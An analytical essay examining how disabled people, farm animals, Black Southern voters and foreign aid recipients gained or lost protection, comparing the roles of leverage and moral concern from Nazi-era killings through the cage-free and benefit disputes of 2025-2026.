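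The halt did not apply to the killing of children, and in August 1942 doctors and nurses began killing adults again, using drugs and starvation. They worked in many scattered institutions, where the killing was harder to notice. Protesters had made open killing politically risky, but they could not monitor all of these institutions. The staff later killed elderly patients, bombing victims and foreign forced labourers too. Historians estimate that about 250,000 people died in all phases, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, so the gassings that Hitler stopped account for less than a third of the deaths.

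In occupied Poland and the neighbouring German provinces, SS and police units had murdered some 30,000 patients by the autumn of 1941, partly to make room for ethnic German settlers. The patients' families and priests had no leverage over the SS.

### Section 504 and the occupation of 1977

American disability rights law began with one sentence, Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which prohibited discrimination against disabled people in any programme that received federal money. Congressional staff had adapted the wording from the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and members of Congress hardly discussed it. President Richard Nixon had vetoed two earlier versions of the act because of their cost. Disabled people had not yet organised a mass campaign for Section 504, but Congress passed it easily because few people realised how much it might cost.

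Hospitals, universities and transit agencies soon realized they might have to rebuild entrances and buy new buses. For nearly four years, the government delayed the regulations that would put the law into effect. On 5 April 1977 disabled protesters occupied federal offices in Washington, San Francisco and several other cities. In Washington, officials refused to let food in, and the protesters left after little more than a day. In San Francisco more than a hundred people stayed for over three weeks, although some needed daily help with breathing equipment, catheters or turning over in bed.

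They could stay because other people supported them. The Black Panther Party brought hot meals every day, the mayor sent washing equipment, and local churches and unions helped. The machinists' union also provided transport for a delegation to Washington. On 28 April the responsible minister, Joseph Califano, signed the regulations.

As in the miners' strike, the timing suggests that the protest mattered. The government had let years pass without acting on its promise, then gave in after 23 days. Disabled people had found some leverage without withholding any work, because the police could not easily drag people out of wheelchairs in front of television cameras. That leverage depended on viewers finding the sight shameful. The Panthers were connected to the protest through Brad Lomax, an occupier and party member with multiple sclerosis, but they gained little materially from feeding the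 other occupiers.

### Why Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 extended the prohibition to private employers, shops, restaurants, transport and local government. The Senate passed its version 76 to 8 in September 1989, and the House of Representatives passed its version 403 to 20 in May 1990. The House then approved the final text 377 to 28, and the Senate approved it 91 to 6.

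Disabled people pushed for the law throughout. In March 1990 about sixty protesters, including an eight-year-old girl with cerebral palsy, left their wheelchairs and crutches and crawled up the steps of the Capitol. The protest probably helped hurry the House, where four committees were examining the bill, but it can't explain the Senate's vote six months earlier. Disabled people also had votes. According to the act, 43 million Americans, about one in six, had disabilities, although many of them did not think of themselves as members of a group.

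Relatives of disabled people were unusually prominent among the congressional supporters of the Americans with Disabilities Act. Senator Tom Harkin, the chief sponsor, had a deaf brother and gave part of his speech on the bill in sign language. Senator Lowell Weicker, who introduced the first version in 1988, had a son with Down syndrome. Senator Edward Kennedy had a sister with an intellectual disability and a son who had lost a leg to cancer. Other supporters had disabilities themselves, including the Republican leader Bob Dole, whose right arm was disabled by a war wound, and Representative Tony Coelho, who had epilepsy. These ties help explain who spent years working on the bill, but they explain the votes less well, since most families include someone with a disability and the opponents presumably had disabled relatives too.

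Supporters also promised savings. The act cited "billions of dollars in unnecessary expenses resulting from dependency and nonproductivity". President George H. W. Bush put the cost of supporting disabled Americans at almost 200 billion dollars a year and argued that many of them wanted to work. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, estimated that accommodating disabled workers would cost employers about 16 million dollars a year. It expected more than 160 million in higher productivity and about 220 million in extra tax revenue and lower benefit payments. This argument made it easier for conservatives to support a new regulation, but it applied only to people who might find work.

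The moral case rested on testimony. The campaigner Justin Dart travelled to every state to collect accounts of discrimination, and a Senate report described a zoo keeper who turned away children with Down syndrome because he feared they would upset the chimpanzees. Legislators who cared only about saving public money would have had no reason to open zoos and cinemas to people who would never work.

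Yet Congress limited what the law required. The law exempted the smallest employers, excused changes that would cause "undue hardship", and required existing shops to remove only barriers they could remove easily. Bus companies got years to install wheelchair lifts. Most of the cost fell on businesses and local governments, so members of Congress could vote for the law without raising federal taxes by much. Sympathy also varied with the disability. The House voted 199 to 187 to let restaurants move workers with HIV out of food-handling jobs, although doctors knew that food did not spread the virus. Negotiators later removed the provision.

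### Employment after the act

Employment did not rise as promised. The economist Thomas DeLeire found in 2000 that the employment rate of disabled men fell by about 7 percentage points after the act passed. Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Angrist reported in 2001 that disabled men and younger disabled women were working less, mainly because firms hired fewer of them.

A law against discrimination can have this effect if employers find it cheaper to reject disabled applicants than to employ them. Suppose a firm is choosing between two equally good applicants. The disabled one needs equipment that costs 900 dollars, and there is a 1 percent chance that the firm will later dismiss him and lose a lawsuit costing 50,000 dollars. Hiring him therefore costs an extra 1,400 dollars on average. If rejected applicants win such a lawsuit only once in a thousand cases, rejecting him costs 50 dollars on average.

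Other economists were less sure that the act was to blame. Christine Jolls and J. J. Prescott compared states that already had similar laws with states that did not. They concluded in 2004 that the duty to accommodate disabled workers had reduced their employment at first, but that something else might explain the later decline. More people were also receiving disability benefits in the 1990s, and surveys define disability differently. In 2024 about 37 percent of disabled Americans aged 16 to 64 had a job, compared with about 75 percent of others.

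The law nonetheless became stronger. The Supreme Court narrowed the definition of disability in a series of decisions starting in 1999, but Congress overruled it in 2008. The House passed its version of the bill by 402 to 17, and no senator formally objected. If legislators had supported the act mainly to save money, their support should have weakened when the savings did not appear. But by then businesses had adapted and disabled people had national organisations to defend the law, so moral conviction alone can't explain its survival.

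### People who could not campaign

Unlike most of the occupiers in San Francisco, people with severe cognitive disabilities could not speak for themselves, plan a protest or explain it to reporters, and many still lived in large state institutions. The population of American state institutions for intellectual disability peaked at nearly 195,000 in 1967. At Willowbrook, on Staten Island, residents lay naked on the floors of overcrowded wards, and researchers infected children with hepatitis to study the disease.

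In 1972, a doctor who had been fired from Willowbrook gave the television reporter Geraldo Rivera a key to the institution. Parents sued the state after Rivera's broadcast, and in 1975 New York agreed to move most of the residents into small homes. Willowbrook closed in 1987. By the late 2010s, fewer than 20,000 people lived in such state institutions across the country.

Parents and lawyers achieved much of this, but governments also had a financial interest. Court-ordered improvements made the old institutions very expensive, and from 1981 the federal government helped states pay for care at home and in the community through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes and many disabled people. Some parents, however, fought to keep institutions open because they trusted the staff and feared that, after their own deaths, a small home would close or neglect their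 child.

Closures went worse where family support and funding were lacking. American states had emptied their psychiatric hospitals earlier and faster, often without funding the clinics that were supposed to replace them, and many former patients ended up homeless or in prison. As in Germany, patients without relatives to defend them fared badly, though American officials neglected them rather than trying to kill them.

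The ADA eventually helped disabled people who had played no part in winning it and were less capable than those who had campaigned for it. Lois Curtis, who had an intellectual disability and schizophrenia, remained in a Georgia hospital for years after her doctors thought she could leave. She needed lawyers to use the ADA, and she kept telephoning a legal aid office to ask when she could get out. In her case, *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999), the Supreme Court ruled by six to three that keeping people in institutions unnecessarily is discrimination under the ADA, although states may take their resources into account.

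There has been less progress on guardianship. A court that finds an adult incapable can give someone else power over her money, home and medical treatment. An estimated 1.3 million American adults live under such orders, and many courts check on guardians only occasionally. In 2013 Jenny Hatch, a Virginian with Down syndrome, persuaded a judge to let her leave a group home and live with friends who would help her make her own decisions. Several states have since recognised this kind of "supported decision-making". It suits people who can express a preference, but those who cannot still depend on a guardian's good faith, which is the problem philosophers found in theories of justice based on bargaining.

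### The benefit disputes of 2025 and 2026

Civil rights laws mostly impose costs on employers and public bodies, but governments weigh benefits against other spending in every budget. Britain's coalition government began replacing its main disability benefit with the personal independence payment (PIP) in 2013, and expected the stricter assessments to reduce the number of claimants by 600,000. *Fairness, generosity and conditionality in the welfare system* (Johnson and Nettle, 2020) shows that PIP ended up with slightly more claimants than the old system would have had, and cost 1 to 2 billion pounds a year more. Three-quarters of the claimants who took their case to a tribunal won.

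Ministers had talked about undeserving recipients, although the measured rate of fraud under the old benefit was only 0.5 percent. Johnson and Nettle argue that such talk persuades voters because people are willing to help those in need but quick to suspect cheating, especially when they don't know any recipients. If so, a government can win support for benefit cuts by suggesting that many claimants are not really disabled, even if the public still cares about disabled people.

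In March 2025 Britain's Labour government proposed to make Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit, harder to get, as part of a package that would save nearly 5 billion pounds a year by 2030. The government estimated that the package would push 250,000 people into relative poverty. More than 120 Labour members of Parliament signed an amendment to block the bill, enough to defeat a government with a majority of more than 160. Ministers first promised to spare existing claimants, then withdrew the PIP changes during the debate on 1 July. The rest of the bill passed by 335 to 260, with 49 Labour members voting against it.

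Charities and disabled people's organisations had supplied the rebels with evidence and letters from claimants. About 3.7 million people in England and Wales received PIP, and many members had won their seats by narrow margins, so they had reason to fear losing the votes of claimants and their families. Some rebels were clearly willing to be punished for their convictions, though. Two weeks later the party suspended four of the rebels for repeatedly breaking discipline.

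The government kept another cut, which roughly halved the health supplement in universal credit, the main working-age benefit, for most new claimants from April 2026. People already receiving the supplement kept the higher rate. People who would become disabled later could not organise against the cut because they did not know who they were, and the fear of becoming disabled was evidently too weak to make others organise against it. Ministers promised not to change the eligibility rules for PIP until after a review with disabled people, which they planned to complete by autumn 2026.

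American defenders of disability benefits had less success in 2025. In 2017, members of the disability group ADAPT lay down outside the Senate leader's office to protest a plan to cap federal Medicaid spending per person. Police carried them away on camera, and the Senate failed to pass the plan. In May 2025, police arrested 26 protesters, several in wheelchairs, at a House committee that was considering new cuts. This time Congress passed the cuts, by 51 to 50 in the Senate and 218 to 214 in the House. The Congressional Budget Office expected the law to reduce federal Medicaid spending by more than 900 billion dollars over ten years.

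Hospitals had also lobbied against the cuts, and Congress added a $50 billion fund for rural health care to win over hesitant senators. The law did not include the cap that ADAPT had fought in 2017, and it exempted disabled people from its new requirement to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. But states that lose federal money may cut home care, because federal law requires them to pay for nursing homes but not for most home care.

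Congress delayed the main cuts until after the November 2026 elections. States must introduce the work requirement by January 2027 unless the federal government gives them more time, and limits on the taxes that many states use to finance Medicaid begin to tighten later that year. The exemption for disabled people will protect only those whom a state recognises as disabled. When Arkansas tried a similar requirement in 2018, about 18,000 people lost their coverage within months, and researchers found that more than 95 percent of the people it applied to already met the requirement or should have been exempt.

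## Animals: what moral concern achieves with no leverage behind it

People with severe cognitive disabilities often had parents who could sue a state or publicly shame a politician. Animals can't vote, strike, testify or agree to terms, and unlike children, they will never be able to. If they gain legal protection, the reason must be moral concern or some third party's interest, so they are the best available test of how much moral concern can achieve by itself.

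Animals have economic value, but it belongs to their owners and is often the reason for the harm. Suppose a shed holds 10,000 hens that each lay 300 eggs a year. If the farmer squeezes in 14,000, crowding might reduce each hen's output to 280 eggs, but the shed produces 3.92 million eggs a year instead of 3 million. The hens are worse off, and the farmer earns more as long as the extra eggs bring in more than the extra birds and feed cost. A slave owner could make a similar calculation, but he had to allow for the risk of flight or revolt.

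### British laws on cattle and experiments

The British act of 1822 made it an offence to beat or ill-treat horses, cattle and sheep. Fines started at ten shillings, about a week's wage for a farm labourer. London had no professional police force yet, so Richard Martin, the member of Parliament behind the act, brought cases to court himself. In 1824 he and others founded the society that became the RSPCA, which hired its own inspectors. Its first secretary, the clergyman Arthur Broome, went to prison for its debts. The law's few supporters were therefore willing to pay for it, although the sums were small.

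Most of the burden fell on drovers, carters and other working men, who could not vote. In 1835 Parliament also banned bull-baiting and cockfighting, which were popular with the poor, but landowners could legally hunt foxes with dogs in England until 2005. The writer Sydney Smith had mocked this kind of selectiveness in 1809, suggesting that one group of moral reformers should openly say it wanted to suppress the vices of people with less than 500 pounds a year.

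In 1876 Parliament began to regulate a more influential group, scientists who experimented on live animals. Campaigners led by the writer Frances Power Cobbe wanted strict limits, and Queen Victoria sympathised, but doctors lobbied hard and the government weakened its bill. Under the final act, scientists needed a licence and normally had to use anaesthetics, but they could apply for exemptions, and prosecuting a licence holder required the home secretary's consent. From 1882 an association of medical researchers advised the government on who should get licences. The number of experiments rose from a few hundred a year around 1880 to more than 90,000 in 1910, although most of the later ones were injections rather than surgery.

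The two acts suggest that a law's strictness depended partly on the power of the people it restrained. Animals were equally powerless in both cases, but doctors, unlike drovers, could bargain with ministers.

### Cages and ballot measures

The European Union's 1999 directive changed how a whole industry kept its animals. In the late 1990s, more than nine in ten of the EU's laying hens lived in battery cages. The directive still allowed "enriched" cages after 2012, but these had to give each hen 750 square centimetres, an increase slightly larger than the area of a postcard.

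Many farmers missed the deadline despite having more than twelve years to prepare. In January 2012, with more than 40 million hens still in illegal cages, the European Commission began proceedings against 13 member states. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against Italy and Greece in 2014. Wholesale egg prices rose by more than half in early 2012 as farmers removed old cages faster than they replaced them, but prices then fell back. By 2025 the share of hens in cages of any kind had fallen to 34.5 percent, or 135.2 million birds, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026). That leaves more than 250 million hens outside cages. National bans and supermarkets' decisions to stop selling caged eggs account for much of this change, since the directive permitted enriched cages.

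In the United States, campaigners went directly to voters. California's Proposition 2 passed in 2008 with 63.5 percent of the vote. Starting in 2015, it required farmers in the state to give hens, breeding pigs and veal calves enough room to turn around and stretch their limbs. Some egg farmers complied by installing larger cages. In 2016, 78 percent of Massachusetts voters approved Question 3, which also banned the sale of products from animals in tight confinement, wherever the farm was. California's Proposition 12, which passed in 2018 with 62.7 percent, explicitly required cage-free housing for hens.

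The costs of these laws often fell outside the state. Massachusetts had hardly any farms that Question 3 would affect. California buys almost all its pork from other states, so pig farmers in Iowa, who had no vote on Proposition 12, had to rebuild their barns or give up the Californian market. But Californians who bought eggs and pork also paid, and voters could have known this beforehand because opponents of the measures had warned of higher prices.

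### What the laws did to hens and prices

The economists Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk estimated in 2018 that the egg rules that took effect in 2015 had left California with about 35 percent fewer hens by the middle of 2016 than it would otherwise have had. Shoppers there at first paid about a third more for a dozen eggs, but by the end of the study the difference had shrunk to 9 percent. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture found that Californian retail prices for the pork cuts covered by Proposition 12 rose by about 20 percent after its pig rules took effect in July 2023.

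Nationwide, the share of hens kept without cages rose from about 12 percent in 2016 to about 40 percent in 2024. The rise reflects both the state laws and promises that McDonald's and many other companies made under pressure from campaigners. Compliance appears good where a law has been in force for some time. In Heslip's *Trump administration's challenge to Michigan cage-free law dismissed* (2026), an industry representative says that all eggs produced in Michigan are now cage-free.

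Cage-free housing doesn't guarantee hens a good life. Hens in large open sheds can peck one another to death, and early cage-free farms often lost more birds than farms with cages. Schuck-Paim and colleagues (2021) combined data on about 6,000 flocks in 16 countries and found that this difference disappeared as farmers gained experience. Cage-free hens can also walk, spread their wings and usually lay in a nest, which hens in barren cages never do.

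Support for these laws has limits. When bird flu killed millions of hens and egg prices reached record levels in early 2025, Nevada suspended its cage-free law for 120 days. The federal government sued California that July and blamed the state's egg laws for high prices. The laws were probably not the only cause. Law360's *Egg Producers Settle Collusion Claims From DOJ, States* reports that three large producers settled claims that they had manipulated a price benchmark to charge more for eggs.

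### How many animals the laws leave out

Farmers and slaughterhouses kill more than 80 billion land animals a year, about nine-tenths of them chickens. In 1961, when the United Nations began to publish comparable figures, the number was about 8 billion. The human population has grown much more slowly, so the number killed per person has risen from fewer than three a year to about ten. These figures exclude fish, which farmers probably kill in even larger numbers.

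The Sentience Institute, which studies the expansion of moral concern, estimated that about three-quarters of the world's farmed land animals live on factory farms. Its estimate for the United States is 99 percent. These estimates classify farms mostly by size, so they depend on the cutoff chosen, but intensive farming is clearly the norm for chickens and pigs in rich countries.

The cage laws hardly affect chickens raised for meat, which farmers keep in crowded sheds rather than cages and slaughter at about six weeks. Breeders have selected these birds to grow so fast that many have trouble walking. No American federal law regulates how farmers house their animals, and the government does not apply its humane slaughter law to poultry. Since the EU adopted its directive in 1999, the number of land animals killed worldwide each year has grown by more than 30 billion. Campaigners have improved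 the lives of hundreds of millions of hens, but the number of animals in intensive farms has continued to rise.

### Voting for hens and buying their eggs

When Californians approved Proposition 2, about 5% of American hens lived outside cages. Anyone who wanted cage-free eggs could already buy them, so most of the people who voted against cages must have been buying eggs from caged hens. The economists Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk (2019) described this pattern in the title of an article, *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*.

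One explanation is that a shopper can do very little alone. Imagine a state with 10 million households, each of which eats the eggs of two hens. Cage-free eggs would cost a household 15 dollars more a year. Suppose one household would pay a ten-thousandth of a cent a year for each hen that leaves its cage. It would not spend 15 dollars to free two hens. But a law would free 20 million hens for the same 15 dollars from this household, which values that result at 20 dollars, so it should vote for the law. Buying caged eggs and voting for the law are therefore consistent, even for a household that cares very little about each hen.

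But people's concern doesn't usually grow in proportion to the number of animals. In a survey by Desvousges and colleagues (1993), people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If voters think about hens in the same way, freeing 20 million is hardly more attractive to them than freeing two, so the difference between how people vote and what they buy needs another explanation.

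One possible explanation is that shoppers aren't thinking about cages. A ballot question brings cages to mind, whereas a shopper in a hurry sees a price and a picture of a barn. Lusk found that demand for cage-free eggs in the San Francisco area rose before the 2008 vote, when the campaign was in the news. In Britain, where producers have had to mark eggs with the farming method since 2004, free-range eggs make up most supermarket egg sales. Clear labels and supermarkets' decisions evidently changed what people bought, although British shoppers may already have cared more.

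The third explanation is that most people's concern is weak. One vote almost never decides a referendum, so people can vote for hens to express disapproval of cruelty while giving up almost nothing. Harris (2021), in *Key Lessons From Social Movement History*, found the same weakness in other movements. Few Americans joined the "free produce" campaign to avoid goods made by slaves, and most people do not buy Fair Trade products even though Fair Trade is widely known.

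If concern is weak, support should fall as proposals become more expensive, and votes on stronger measures fit this prediction.

| Vote | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2008 | Room to turn around for hens, pigs and calves | 63.5% |
| Massachusetts, 2016 | Similar rules, plus a sales ban | 78% |
| California, 2018 | Cage-free hens and larger pens, plus a sales ban | 62.7% |
| Switzerland, 2022 | End intensive farming within 25 years | 37% |
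| Denver, 2024 | Ban slaughterhouses in the city | 36% |
| Sonoma County, California, 2024 | Ban large livestock farms | 15% |

The places differ, and in Denver and Sonoma voters knew that particular local workers and farmers would suffer. Still, the results are very different from what people tell pollsters. In a 2017 Sentience Institute survey, 47 percent of American adults agreed with banning slaughterhouses. Only about 4 percent of Americans call themselves vegetarian, according to Gallup, and that figure has not risen since the late 1990s. Farm Sanctuary's *Oppose the Save Our Bacon Act!* cites a campaigners' poll in which eight in ten voters supported confinement bans in their own state. That finding is more believable, because voters have passed laws of this kind.

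These explanations can all be true at once, even for the same voter. Low sales don't prove that a law is impossible. Harris found that in several movements, laws changed before the behaviour they regulated did, and that legislators' attitudes mattered more than public opinion.

### Affection for pets

Americans spent about $150 billion on their pets in 2024, which shows that many people will make sacrifices for an animal. But *Animal Rights Unraveled* (Chiesa, 2016) distinguishes a dog lover who eats steak from an ethical vegan. The dog lover cares mostly about one species, feels a personal bond with the animals she protects, and objects mainly to their pain. The ethical vegan can refuse to eat a chicken without feeling close to it, and often objects to treating animals as commodities even if they don't suffer.

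The law mostly protects the animals people are fond of. Every American state now treats serious cruelty to a dog as a felony, but most exempt customary farming practices. Farmers routinely castrate piglets without pain relief, while someone who did this to a puppy would risk prosecution. Pigs are not obviously less intelligent or less sensitive than dogs, so the different treatment has more to do with people's relationships with them. Pet owners, like the relatives of disabled people, have votes and money and want protection for those they love, whereas the owners of farm animals are the people whom welfare laws restrict.

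In January 2024, South Korea's National Assembly voted 208 to 0 to ban the breeding and slaughter of dogs for meat from 2027. Farmers were keeping roughly half a million dogs for meat at the time. More Koreans had come to keep dogs as pets and fewer ate dog meat, so the ban had become both more popular and less costly. It protected farmed dogs that nobody kept as pets, which shows that affection for pets can extend to other animals of the same species. But it did not cover the country's much larger pig and chicken industries.

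The history of animal protection laws suggests that Singer's escalator of reason is unreliable, and that many people accept that a dog's pain matters without accepting the same about a pig's. In November 1933, four months after its sterilisation law, the Nazi government passed one of the strictest animal protection laws of its time. Concern for animals evidently did not make that government more likely to protect powerless people.

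### The disputes of late 2026

In Europe, 1.4 million people signed an official petition to end cages, and in 2021 the Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023. It didn't, and the organisers sued. On 25 November 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty to publish a new timetable. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) points out that the Court did not order the Commission to ban cages. The institute fears that the ruling will discourage the Commission from making promises with deadlines.

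By then a draft law on hens had leaked. FarmingUK reports that it would give existing farms 12 years to convert, so some hens could remain in cages until 2040, and that the Commission planned to present it on 9 December. The draft would also end the routine killing of male chicks, about 330 million a year, after five years. The Commission estimated that both measures together would add about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of producing an egg. Someone who eats 200 eggs a year would pay about 60 cents more if producers passed on the whole cost. The long delay is striking given such a small sum, but replacing a building costs a farmer a lot, and farmers follow these negotiations much more closely than people who eat eggs.

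Pigs may wait longer. Compassion in World Farming's *It's time to end cages* notes that the Commission had promised a proposal for them by mid-2027, but its 2027 work programme does not mention one.

Britain's government has proposed to ban new enriched cages in England from January 2027 and all enriched cages from 2032, but by November 2026 it had not made a final decision. *End the Cage Age for UK hens* puts the number of British hens still in cages at almost six million. Farmers worry about foreign competition, and a report described in FarmingUK's *British egg farmers face cheaper import threat under proposed cage ban* (2026) warned that a ban without matching import rules could let cheaper foreign eggs undercut them. In that case, the ban would move some of the caging abroad instead of ending it.

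In the United States, the pork industry lost at the ballot box and, in 2023, at the Supreme Court, which upheld Proposition 12 by five votes to four. It then asked Congress to override the state laws. The House of Representatives included the override, the Save Our Bacon Act, in its version of the farm bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text they released on 6 December 2026. According to Humane World Action Fund's *Major victory for farmed animals* (2026), this was the fifth such attempt to fail since 2008, and the override would also have threatened similar laws in 14 other states. Congress still had to pass the bill and hoped to do so by 11 December.

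The winning side had economic interests behind it as well as moral concern. *House, Senate release farm bill deal* (Zajkowski, 2026) credits pressure from independent livestock producers as well as expensive campaigns by animal-rights activists in an election year. More than 5,300 farmers and producers had opposed the override, according to Humane World Action Fund. Those who had already paid for larger pens would have lost money if Congress had let competitors sell cheaper pork in California. The laws had therefore created a group with an economic interest in keeping them, much as child labour bans did in Doepke and Zilibotti's model.

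The courts have been less predictable. In October a federal judge dismissed the government's case against Michigan's egg law, but only because the government lacked standing to sue (Arney, *Federal judge dismisses Department of Justice lawsuit over Michigan's cage-free egg law*, 2026). A judge in California let the similar case there go ahead and allowed the state to appeal (Law360, *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law*). On 2 November a state judge struck down Arizona's cage-free rule, rejecting the state agriculture department's claim to broad regulatory authority (Fischer, *Judge axes Arizona's cage-free egg rule*, 2026). Voters had never approved that rule, so its defeat is weak evidence about public support for the ballot measures.

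### Whether concern could win more

On one reading of this record, moral concern alone wins real reforms, but only cheap ones. Voters have accepted eggs that cost about a tenth more and pork that costs about a fifth more, but they have rejected measures that threatened the meat industry itself. The British Parliament reached a similar limit in 1846, when it kept the anti-slavery patrols but let cheap slave-grown sugar into the country. Restricting meat would be more like keeping out the sugar than keeping the patrols, because people would notice meat's higher price or absence every day.

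More optimistic observers reply that the movement is young and that slavery also once looked permanent. They can point out that the growth of factory farming doesn't show that the cause is hopeless, since the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860, five years before slavery was abolished. There is also a little evidence that concern is growing. Nearly the same share of Californians voted for Proposition 12 as had voted for Proposition 2 ten years earlier, even though Proposition 12 demanded more.

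The movement's youth, however, explains less of its limited progress than it may seem to. Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* brought factory farming to the British public's attention in 1964. British abolitionists took 51 years from the founding of their London committee in 1787 to the end of apprenticeship in 1838, and campaigners against factory farming have already had 62. Concern for animals has also weakened before. The Japanese emperor Tenmu restricted meat-eating in 675, and later rulers renewed such bans for centuries, but the taboo largely disappeared after Japan opened to the West in the nineteenth century.

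Pessimists add that animal advocates lack several advantages that earlier movements had. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano could describe what had happened to them, and rebels could make it dangerous to delay abolition. Religious Dissenters were a far larger share of British voters after 1832 than vegetarians are of Americans today. Campaigners against the slave trade also asked most Britons to change little in their own lives. Demand for meat is still growing in poorer countries, where animal welfare laws are often weak or absent.

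Campaigners disagree about whether modest reforms help or hinder a larger change. Those who want to abolish the ownership of animals argue that better cages soothe people's consciences and prolong the industry. Chiesa finds no empirical evidence for this and objects that rejecting such reforms would sacrifice animals alive now for an uncertain hope of abolition. Harris finds some weak evidence of complacency in other movements, but also cases in which modest reforms did not prevent radical ones.

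Animals could also gain more protection without more concern for them if protecting them became cheaper. Germany and France banned the routine killing of male chicks from 2022, after companies had developed ways to identify a chick's sex inside the egg. Meat grown from cells could have a much larger effect if it became as cheap and as good as meat from animals. But livestock producers would then have more reason to fight it, and by the end of 2025 seven US states had already banned or suspended its sale.

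## Whether protection lasts when its supporters lose interest

Voters approved most of the American cage laws within the last twenty years, and the groups that campaigned for them still defend them in court. Older protections are better evidence of what happens after campaigners lose interest. Two that depended heavily on outsiders are federal protection of Black voters in the American South after 1865 and rich countries' aid to poor ones.

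### How Black Southerners lost the vote

Between 1865 and 1870 the United States added three amendments to its Constitution. The Thirteenth abolished slavery, the Fourteenth promised everyone equal protection of the laws, and the Fifteenth prohibited states from denying anyone the vote because of race. Congress had already put most of the defeated South under army command in 1867 and required elections in which Black men could vote. About 2,000 Black men held public office during Reconstruction, which ended in 1877.

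The Republicans who controlled Congress had moral reasons for this policy, but they also needed Black votes. Ulysses Grant won the presidency in 1868 by about 300,000 votes, and Black men probably cast more than that for him. In 1871, when the Ku Klux Klan was terrorising Black voters in South Carolina, Grant suspended habeas corpus in nine counties and sent soldiers to arrest hundreds of suspects. The Klan there soon collapsed, so federal protection could work when the government was willing to use force.

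Northern interest was already fading. The American Anti-Slavery Society disbanded in 1870 because most of its members thought the Fifteenth Amendment had completed their work. A depression began in 1873, and the next year the Democrats, who opposed Reconstruction, won the House of Representatives. After a disputed election, Rutherford Hayes became president in 1877. That April he ordered the soldiers guarding the statehouses of South Carolina and Louisiana back to their barracks, and the last Republican governments in the South fell.

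Many Black men kept voting through the 1880s despite fraud and violence. In 1890 the House passed a bill for federal supervision of elections by 155 votes to 149, but it failed in the Senate after several western Republicans withdrew their support. That same year, Mississippi adopted a constitution designed to exclude Black voters, and other Southern states followed. According to San Francisco University High School's *Disenfranchisement by the numbers*, Black voting in the South had fallen by 65 percent by 1895, and white voting by 26 percent. President William McKinley nonetheless said in 1897 that free and fair elections were "more universally enjoyed to-day than ever before".

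Louisiana's new constitution of 1898 took effect without a popular vote. It required everyone to register again and to prove that they could read and write or owned enough property. Poor and illiterate whites could avoid this test through the "grandfather clause", which, according to History Matters, let men register if they or an ancestor could have voted in 1867, before Black Southerners had the vote. The Equal Justice Initiative puts the number of registered Black voters before the new constitution at 130,000. 64 Parishes gives 5,320 for 1900, alongside 125,437 white voters. Black people were then nearly half of the state's population but only 4 percent of its registered voters. By 1922, 64 Parishes reports, only 598 Black voters were registered.

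In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), the Supreme Court refused a Black man's request to order Alabama to register him and thousands of others to vote. Justice Holmes wrote that such an order would be useless if most white people in the state meant to keep Black people from voting, and that relief would have to come from the state itself or from Congress. But Congress did not even use the Fourteenth Amendment's penalty, which takes seats in the House from states that deny men the vote.

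Southern landowners still depended on Black workers, but this gave the workers little leverage because vagrancy laws and debts to their employers made it dangerous to stop work. The Republican Party no longer needed their votes, and McKinley won in 1896 without carrying any former Confederate state. Since Northern conviction and the party's need for Black votes faded over the same years, we can't tell from the timing which mattered more.

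### How the amendments came back into use

The Fourteenth and Fifteenth Amendments were never repealed. The Supreme Court used the Fifteenth to strike down grandfather clauses in 1915 and whites-only primaries in 1944, and it used the Fourteenth against school segregation in 1954. Congress based the Voting Rights Act of 1965 on the Fifteenth. The act suspended literacy tests in much of the South and let federal officials register voters. By 1967 the share of eligible Black people registered to vote had risen from 7 to 60 percent in Mississippi and from 32 to 59 percent in Louisiana.

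The Reconstruction amendments made the Voting Rights Act much easier to pass because it needed only ordinary legislation. A new amendment would have needed approval from 38 of the 50 states, so the eleven former Confederate states could have blocked it with only two allies. Congress had secured the earlier amendments in the 1860s, when Republicans held two-thirds majorities and could make ratification a condition for readmitting Southern states. A law that is hard to repeal can therefore preserve what its supporters achieved during a brief period of strong support.

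But the text did nothing for most Black Southerners for about seventy years. It became useful again when people had the power to demand enforcement. By the 1960s, millions of Black Americans had moved to Northern and Western cities where they could vote, and protesters in the South risked their lives to put the issue on national television. Laws that are hard to change also preserve injustice. The Louisiana convention of 1898 let juries convict without a unanimous verdict, so that a few Black jurors could not affect the result. The state's voters abolished that rule only in 2018.

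### Why rich countries give aid

Foreign aid is a useful comparison because its recipients cannot vote in the countries that pay for it. In *Moral Vision in International Politics* (1993), the political scientist David Lumsdaine argued that moral conviction was the main reason for aid between 1949 and 1989. Sweden, Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands gave some of the largest shares of their income, whereas donors acting mainly out of self-interest should have been most generous when they had many allies and markets to protect. Lumsdaine also found that countries with generous welfare programmes at home gave more abroad, and that support for aid came largely from people who also cared about domestic poverty. He acknowledged that donors had other motives but thought these could not explain the whole pattern.

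In *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?*, the economists Alesina and Dollar (2000) used regression analysis to compare the aid each country received with its income, population, trade policy, political system, colonial history and voting record at the United Nations. They found that political and strategic considerations influenced aid as much as recipients' economic needs and policies did. In their earlier working paper, they had written that these considerations mattered "much more". A former colony with a closed economy and an undemocratic government could receive more aid than an equally poor, better-governed country that had never been a colony.

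The Nordic countries gave more to poor and well-governed countries, while France favoured its former colonies and the United States sent exceptionally large amounts to Egypt and Israel. The result on UN votes is less reliable than the others because it varies with how researchers measure agreement between two countries.

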